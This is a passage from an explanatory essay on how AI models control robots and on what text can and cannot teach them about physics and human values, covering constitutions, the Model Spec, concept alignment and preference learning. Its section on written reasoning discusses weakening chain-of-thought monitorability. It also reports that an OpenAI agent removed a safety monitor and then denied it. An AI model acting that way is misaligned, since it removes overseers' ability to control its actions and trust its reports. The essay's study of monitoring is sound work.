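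The piano and the abacus have parts that stay in place, so a program that works in one scene may need only small changes in the next, whereas laundry changes shape whenever the robot touches it. This could explain why the models did so well on some tasks and so badly on others, though the test did not check it. The result is hard to compare with the humanoid that no model could get off the floor in July, because the score doesn't measure how much of the balancing a model did itself.

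### What demonstrations and extra steps add

The same model can look weak or strong on the same tasks, depending on what else it has to work with. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports Astra's results on RoboDojo under many conditions. The pretrained policy in these experiments, π0.5, succeeded 6.9% of the time on its own.

| What Astra used | Success |
|---|---|
| Joint angles | 9.7% |
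| Gripper positions | 15.6% |
| Gripper positions, with a choice of how many moves to send at once | 20.0% |
| Proposals from π0.5, which Astra could change | up to 25.8% |
| Demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Demonstrations and proposals from π0.5 | 54.2% |
| Demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps | 81.9% |

Joint angles and gripper positions can describe the same movement. To move a cup 10 centimetres to the left, a model can change one coordinate of the gripper's position, and other software works out the joint angles. If the model has to set the angles itself, it may need to change several together, by amounts that depend on the arm's position. Astra did better when software converted gripper positions into joint angles.

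The demonstrations were recordings of the task done successfully. Before the test, Astra studied them and wrote itself a package of notes, example movements and code. Its network did not change, but it started the test with far more information than a person gets from a one-line instruction. The packages helped less when the new tasks differed from the recorded ones.

Astra and π0.5 did better together than either did alone, whereas in July the models had made MolmoAct worse on familiar tasks. This may be partly because π0.5 was weak on RoboDojo, which left more to correct. The policy can still do most of the moving in such a pair. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that 85.6% of the control steps in a similar combination followed the policy. That figure doesn't measure how much each contributed to a success, because one well-timed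 correction may matter more than hundreds of ordinary steps.

### From simulation to real robots

Real robots rarely have recordings of the exact task, and they can't pause the world. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports tests on eight real robot set-ups, where Astra had human-written instructions but no demonstrations.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
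| Folding cloth with one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigation and search | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

A robot can place a rigid object with some error, but it has to line up a plug almost exactly and push against resistance as the plug goes in. In simulation, a model can miss and try again with little consequence, but on the real robots, some mistakes triggered a safety stop and long attempts overheated the motors.

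The written instructions sometimes contained knowledge that Astra lacked. With one pair of robot hands, it failed to grasp anything in three attempts. After a person wrote grasping routines for the hands, it succeeded three times out of three. For another robot, Astra wrote its own description by reading the manufacturer's documents and checking the sensors and controls.

Astra could also find ways to get a better view. One arm of a two-armed robot was holding a flower, but that arm's camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase from its position. Astra moved the other arm until its camera could see the mouth, then put the flower in. Human demonstrations rarely show this because the operators usually watch the robot from outside.

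Slowness was a bigger problem. On RoboDojo, the usual limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computing time per attempt. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese report on the robotics industry, describes a test in which dropping a pen into a holder took four hours and cost $55.

The researchers therefore built a simulated apartment in which time kept passing while Astra worked out what to do. Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. By the time it did so, about 90 seconds had passed and the egg was charred. In another episode, it put away the milk and then carried fruit to the table, leaving the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes. Astra could no doubt have explained that a refrigerator should be closed, so it seems to have had the knowledge but not used it.

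### Learning from interaction

If text and pictures leave something out, a model might learn it by acting and seeing the results, as children seem to do. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal model, and pictures of block towers. In one task, the model had to classify a tower as stable or unstable. In others, it had to output numbers that would move a misplaced block to the right position.

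Some copies of the model learned by trial and reward, giving 16 answers for each picture and receiving rewards based on how good each answer was. Other copies learned from examples of correct answers. Both methods worked very well on the task the model had practised, so the real test was whether the learning transferred to other tasks. The table gives average scores for judging whether a tower was stable, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an unusable one.

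| Task practised | Trial and reward | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Centring the top block | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Moving a block on the floor sideways | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Moving a block on the floor sideways and up | −0.26 | 0.51 |

Practice at centring the top block seems to have helped somewhat with judging stability. Trial and reward did better there but worse in the other rows, so the results don't show a general advantage for interaction. The negative score means that many answers were unusable, probably because the model had become used to replying with two numbers, so the score may not reflect a failure to understand towers.

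Transfer failed even between very similar tasks. A model that had learned to centre a block on the floor scored close to 0 out of 20 at centring the top block of a tower. The scoring was strict, however. If the tower stood, the score was

20 × e^(−d²)

where d is the block's distance from the best position. An answer one unit off therefore scored about 7.4 and an answer two units off about 0.4, so a low average doesn't prove that the towers fell.

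The researchers also probed the model's internal activity and could read physical properties such as stability from it very well. The model had information about the towers that it did not reliably use on new tasks.

This interaction was very limited. The model gave an answer and got a reward, without watching a tower fall over several steps or feeling a block slip. A child playing with blocks gets much more information from each mistake. The study is good evidence that adding rewards to a task does not automatically teach general physics, but it doesn't show that richer interaction would also fail to teach it.

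Practice had similarly narrow effects in other tests. Berman and colleagues had models plan a robot's whole route from a map. A few practice runs helped on an easy course, but on a harder one, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs. Artificial Analysis tested somewhat broader transfer by having models use their notes in new rooms, but the task stayed the same. The hardest transfer tests for animals that have learned about one trap require more than this.

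### What the gains say about text

The models that now control robots well have learned from images, so their success can't show that text was enough. Some may also have learned from robot data. Berman and colleagues say the general-purpose models they tested had no robotics training. It is less clear whether Astra had any. *GPT-6 Astra降维打击具身智能？* (胡, 2026) reports that Wang Qian, who runs a competing robotics company, said in September that OpenAI had bought large amounts of robot data and used some of it to train Astra. *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (胡, 2026) reported in November that several people in the industry also said OpenAI had bought such data before the release.

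These people have a reason to say so, because their own companies offer robot data. Buying data also doesn't prove that a company trained on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which fits either account. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can control an arm without special robot training, but this means that users don't have to train it further, not that Astra had never learned from robot data.

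Text probably did contribute to some of the successes. A model has to work out a chess move or a sum before it moves a piece or a bead, and text covers such problems well. Writing a controller for a pendulum is probably the clearest case of written knowledge leading to physical control, since both the formula and the programming language appear in many documents. Berman and colleagues note that a model can solve such simple control problems with little or no visual input.

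Language can also help a model keep track of what it learns while acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra explored unfamiliar games, wrote down their rules in a logical shorthand, and used these notes to plan. It needed fewer actions than a typical person on 96% of the levels. But the games change only when the player moves, so Astra could plan without the time pressure of a physical task like frying an egg.

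The contribution of text is hardest to see in tasks that depend on force and touch. According to 申's *GPT-6 Astra来了，稚晖君为什么说本体越来越重要?*, the robot maker AgiBot reports that Astra's success rates on fast, delicate tasks of this kind are essentially zero. AgiBot sells robots and develops its own models, so it is not a neutral judge, but its report is consistent with Astra's failure to insert the plug in 11 attempts. Even if Astra learned from pressure-sensor recordings, it would still have to react before the plug jammed.

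Berman and colleagues also compared words and pictures more directly, by replacing the robot's camera images with detailed descriptions written by another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they had more trouble with pictures than with words. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests that they were getting details from the pictures that the descriptions left out. This comparison tests how well words can describe a scene during a task. To find out what a model learned from text beforehand, researchers would have to put a text-only model in control of the same robot.

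## What this means for teaching models values through language

Developers mostly use words to tell models how to behave. Text leaves out some of what people know about the physical world, so it may also leave out some of what a model needs to act on human values.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a long document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access models. The company uses the document to produce training examples and rank possible responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

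Claude's Constitution generally favors explaining reasons over laying down rules. Rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they can fail in situations nobody anticipated. A narrow rule can also teach the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discussed their emotions, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs. The constitution still includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

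OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

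Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes a model can make, which are following instructions too literally and acting on its own private judgment of what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they might regret it, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's five values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic puts more weight on character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

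Neither company thinks its document is enough. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Askell and colleagues trace most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. A better description of human values would do little to fix the last two.

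### From a value to an action

Suppose a woman tells a household robot to clear the table carefully. The table holds some plates, four wet wine glasses, a cracked bowl that belonged to her mother, and her son's half-finished jigsaw. What she cares about can affect the robot's movements only indirectly. She puts part of it into words, the model connects those words to concepts and interprets the situation, and the robot acts.

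| Link | A possible failure | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Her value | She has not thought about the jigsaw and will mind only once it is gone | A question that makes her think about it |
| Her wording | She wants the jigsaw left alone but does not mention it | "Leave the jigsaw" |
| The model's concept | It takes "carefully" to mean "slowly" | An explanation, or examples of care |
| Its reading of the situation | It does not notice that the glasses are wet | "The glasses are wet" |
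| The robot's action | Its grip is too loose | A touch sensor and practice |

Different failures can have the same result, such as a broken glass. One way to tell which failure occurred is to try the remedies one at a time. If telling the robot that the glasses are wet is enough to change how it carries them, the model had already learned what to do about wet glasses. If the robot still drops one, more text about care will probably not help.

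The weakest link limits what better wording can achieve. If each of the four links after her value works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four work together about 81% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If the grip works only half the time, the result falls to 43%, and perfect wording would raise it only to 45%. But real links are not independent. A model with information about how weak its grip is can carry one glass at a time, so good judgment can partly make up for a poor grip.

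Both companies try to strengthen the wording link by having the model fill in what people leave unsaid. Askell and colleagues call these unstated standards "background desiderata". Someone who asks Claude to fix a program probably wants to keep it in the same programming language, but might not mention this even if asked about their goals. The jigsaw is a similar case. OpenAI has added guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If the woman had told the robot the day before how long her son had spent on the jigsaw, she might not need to mention the jigsaw again.

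### The same word for different concepts

A model can fill in what someone leaves unsaid only if it understands their words roughly as they do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that developers need to align a model's concepts with people's before they can align its values. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. It would have kept using the right word until someone showed it a wolf on grass or a dog in the snow.

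A difference in concepts can look like a difference in values. Young children tend to think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after seeing the same amount poured into both. A child and an adult could both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about how to pour it. Explaining fairness would not settle the disagreement, because the child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume.

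Rane and colleagues also draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean something like "part of a rabbit that is still attached", and more pointing would not rule that out. Quine's problem arises for people as well as models, so it does not show that models are worse off. People do have the advantage of similar experiences with things like apples, so two people can safely assume that they mean nearly the same thing by "apple". For words like "love" or "democracy", experience is often not enough, and people have to talk to each other to work out what they mean.

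Unlike the wolf classifier, language models can take part in such conversations. The woman could ask whether moving slowly is enough to count as careful, or whether leaving the glasses on the table all night would be. She could learn a good deal from the model's answers, but only about the concept it uses in conversation. If a pretrained policy moves the arm, that policy may have learned a different connection between "carefully" and movement, or none at all.

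### Why values may be easier to learn than physics

People teach and argue about values largely in words. Parents tell children over and over to be gentle with the cat, but nobody needs to tell them that a spoon can't pass through a table. Laws, novels, advice columns and restaurant reviews all contain information about what people mind and why. Reporting bias may even help, because people write more about broken promises than about kept ones, and each complaint reveals a norm.

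Tests of word ratings also give some reason for hope, since models matched people's ratings more closely on how pleasant or exciting a thing is than on how it involves the senses and the body. In a more direct test in 2023, Danica Dillion and others had GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, judge 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies. Its judgments correlated with people's average judgments at 0.95.

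That is a remarkable match, but it is mostly evidence about the concept link. The model may have learned something about these particular scenarios from published papers, and an average hides disagreements between people. More importantly, somebody had already picked out the morally important parts of each situation and put them into words. When a scenario says that a man left a saucepan handle sticking out near a toddler, the model doesn't have to notice the handle itself, as a robot in a kitchen would.

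Knowing what people value is also different from acting on those values. A con artist, for example, has to understand trust very well. A text-only model could likewise predict moral judgments perfectly and use this ability to deceive people, so developers need to train it further to act on the values it can describe. This training would be needed even if text contained everything about human values.

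### Values that people feel or show

A model may also fail to use what it knows about feelings. When describing abstract words freely, leading models mentioned emotions less than people did. A robot with this weakness could say, if asked, that the woman would be upset to lose her mother's bowl, but still stack the plates on top of it.

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues discuss a similar request, to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. They think a robot needs to know where the cup is, how it will behave when moved, how to grasp it, what the speaker intends, and what breaking it would mean physically, socially and emotionally. A child handles and drops things before learning the word "fragile", whereas most current robot systems start with a language model and add other kinds of knowledge to it.

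The order may matter for values too. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that people's care for one another depends on feelings and on the systems that regulate the body. Through hunger and pain, for example, a person can sense that something is wrong without anyone supplying a reward. People also express some of what they value through tone and movement, and can show gratitude or disappointment in how they hand someone an object. The way the woman puts the bowl down might show how much it means to her. People never write most of this down, just as they don't write down how hard to grip a glass.

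None of this proves that a model needs feelings to act well. Pezzulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether training on data that others have selected will run into fundamental limits, and that many biological details may be unnecessary. A smoke alarm protects people without caring about them, but it responds only to the danger its designers had in mind, while a worried parent also looks for dangers that nobody has listed. A model without feelings would need something else to make it look for those dangers.

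### Preventing physical harm

People disagree much less about serious physical harm than about most moral questions. Almost everyone agrees that toddlers should not get burned, so the hard part for a robot is foreseeing the burn. Newsroom America reports that, in OpenAI's Spec, minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

OpenAI also wants GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. That seems sensible for robots, since a model could mistake a real kitchen for a simulated one and be careless about breaking a glass. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all the effects of an action, not just the side effects.

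Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure how well models recognise physical danger. For the first version, released in 2025, Pierre Sermanet and others used generative models to turn hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes into situations where a robot might do something undesirable. They also had models write constitutions for robots from real-world data and amend the rules to make them less crude. With the best of these constitutions, a model's answers agreed with human judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none.

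ASIMOV-2.0, released later that year, turned injury reports into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, and tested whether models detected the risk and chose to intervene. It also tested whether models stayed within the limits of a particular robot, such as how much it could lift. This is closer to the problem in the kitchen, because the model has to find the danger in a picture instead of reading about it.

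The models may have scored better with a constitution because they lacked foresight, not necessarily because they lacked the right values. A rule such as "never leave a hot pan within a child's reach" also contains a prediction about what would happen, so it can help a model that would not have foreseen the harm. Researchers could test foresight and values separately by asking a model what will happen next in a scene, then how bad that would be, and then watching what it does.

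| Predicts the burn | Judges it to be bad | What the robot does | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Nothing | Missing foresight |
| Yes | No | Nothing | Missing values |
| Yes, when asked | Yes, when asked | Nothing | Knowledge it did not use |
| Yes | Yes | Moves the pan too late | Slow or clumsy action |

An overall score such as 84.3% does not distinguish between these causes. When the injury is serious and obvious, the least common cause is probably that the model lacks the right values, since it can easily learn from text that burning a child is bad. GPT-6 Astra's charred egg belongs in the last row.

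Values matter more when people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. An elderly man may want to climb a ladder to change a light bulb, and his daughter may want the robot to stop him. OpenAI's values of minimising harm and supporting human agency conflict here. Even a perfect prediction of his chance of falling would not settle whether the robot should interfere.

### What written reasoning can reveal

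Developers also rely on language to check what models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often have a second model review this text alongside the first model's actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this practice. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring should be able to catch mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

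This kind of oversight is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

Taylor and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that use software tools. When a model controls a robot clearing a table, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could miss a danger even if the model wrote down everything it could. The model may never have learned how easily a wet glass slips from a particular gripper, because nobody has written about it, and its reasoning would then contain no warning. A second model that learned from much the same text would probably have the same gap and approve the plan. Measurements from the gripper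 would help both models, but more reasoning would not.

In other cases, a model has information but doesn't put it into words, like the model that did not reliably use the information it had about block towers. A direct question or a probe might recover such knowledge. A pretrained policy is an extreme case because it turns "pick up the glass" into joint movements without producing any text, so there is no reasoning about the grip for a monitor to read.

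The two problems are easy to confuse because the written reasoning looks the same in both. A correct answer to a direct question shows that the model had the knowledge. A wrong answer or a failed probe is less conclusive. But if the model fails every such test and then succeeds after receiving a page of measurements, it probably lacked the information on that page.

A model can also write false statements. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In such cases, the record of what an agent did is better evidence than its own account. For a robot, that record could include video and force sensor readings, which would also show mistakes that neither model had described.

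### Learning from what people do

If people can't say everything they value, a model might learn the rest by watching them. The woman could clear the table a few times while the robot recorded her. She would leave the jigsaw where it was and carry the bowl separately with both hands, and the recording would show this even if she never mentioned it. A demonstration can repair the wording link, and may also help with the action link if the robot's body is similar enough to a person's.

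People act on their beliefs as well as their values, which makes it hard to infer their values from their actions. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what someone wants from what they do. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

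The standard method uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each preference is, given her behaviour:

P(preference | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preference) × P(preference)

The researchers' alternative also considers what she might believe about the routes:

P(preference, belief | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preference, belief) × P(preference, belief)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. An observer sees Alice in three neighbourhoods. In one, the bakery is easy to reach and she goes there. In the other two, it is behind an unlocked building and she goes to the restaurant. Before watching her, the observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer the bakery or the restaurant, and that there is an even chance she knows about unlocked buildings. She acts in line with her preference and beliefs 95% of the time.

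| Explanation | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the buildings | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Prefers the bakery, does not know | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Prefers the restaurant, knows or does not know | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |

An observer who assumes that she knows must ignore the second row, and so gives the bakery only a 5% chance of being her favourite, while an observer who allows for both beliefs gives it about 90%.

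Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes, where some walkers didn't know that light blue squares were shortcuts. When a walker could reach its preferred goal in only one of three mazes without the shortcuts, the standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence. The method that also accounted for beliefs inferred the right one. The researchers showed the same routes to 100 people and asked what each walker wanted and whether it knew about the shortcuts. People took the walkers' beliefs into account, and their answers were much closer to the second method's.

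They also give a limit on how far apart two machines' results can be if one allows for the person's beliefs and the other does not:

gap ≤ γR / (1 − γ)² × D

R is the largest possible reward. D measures how far the person's beliefs about what each action leads to are from the truth. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, γ / (1 − γ)² rises from 90 to 9,900. In the worst case, then, a small misunderstanding about what someone believes can matter a great deal when their plans extend far into the future.

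The woman's demonstrations could mislead the robot in the same way. If she carries the cracked bowl by its rim because she hasn't noticed the crack, the robot may learn that she doesn't mind whether it breaks. More recordings of the same mistake would only make the robot more confident in its wrong conclusion.

### Choices, sensors and tests

People who can't describe what they want can often choose between two examples of it. Developers use this in preference comparisons, where a person picks the better of two responses. A standard formula turns the choices into scores, a and b:

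P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If people choose response A over response B 73% of the time, A scores about 1 point higher. If they choose A 88% of the time, the difference is about 2 points. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses with high scores.

Preference comparisons help mainly with the wording and concept links, because people can reward care without defining it. But raters can judge only what they see, so someone comparing two written plans for clearing the table may pick the more considerate-sounding one without realising that the gripper can't hold a wet glass. Videos of the robot would show the broken glass, so rating them would also provide information about the last two links. A model that does the ranking itself using a constitution will tend to repeat any mistake in its own concepts.

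Sensor feedback helps a robot read the situation and act. A pressure sensor can detect a glass that is starting to slip, even if no document describes that glass or that gripper. But it would register the same slip for the mother's bowl as for a plastic one, so someone would still need to tell or show the robot which objects matter.

Pezzulo and colleagues go further and suggest that robots learn through continuous interaction with people. This could help with several links at once, because a person can gasp when the robot picks up the bowl, explain why, and watch it try again. Rane and colleagues similarly think that people and models need to adjust their concepts to each other during conversation. Both proposals would be slower and more expensive than training on text, and Pezzulo and colleagues expect them to require substantial new methods.

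Tests of behaviour can show where to look for a fault, though they don't repair it. The useful tests change a single detail, like the altered traps in the animal experiments. The robot should carry fewer glasses at once if they are wet, put the jigsaw away if the boy has said he is finished, and slow down when a toddler comes into the room. A robot that does everything slowly may never break a glass in an ordinary test, but it would fail these tests.

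One round of testing would not be enough, because households and their values change. The boy will eventually lose interest in jigsaws, for example, and the robot will need some way to find out. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, suggests that no single mechanism can align a system's values and recommends monitoring the system regularly for as long as people use it.
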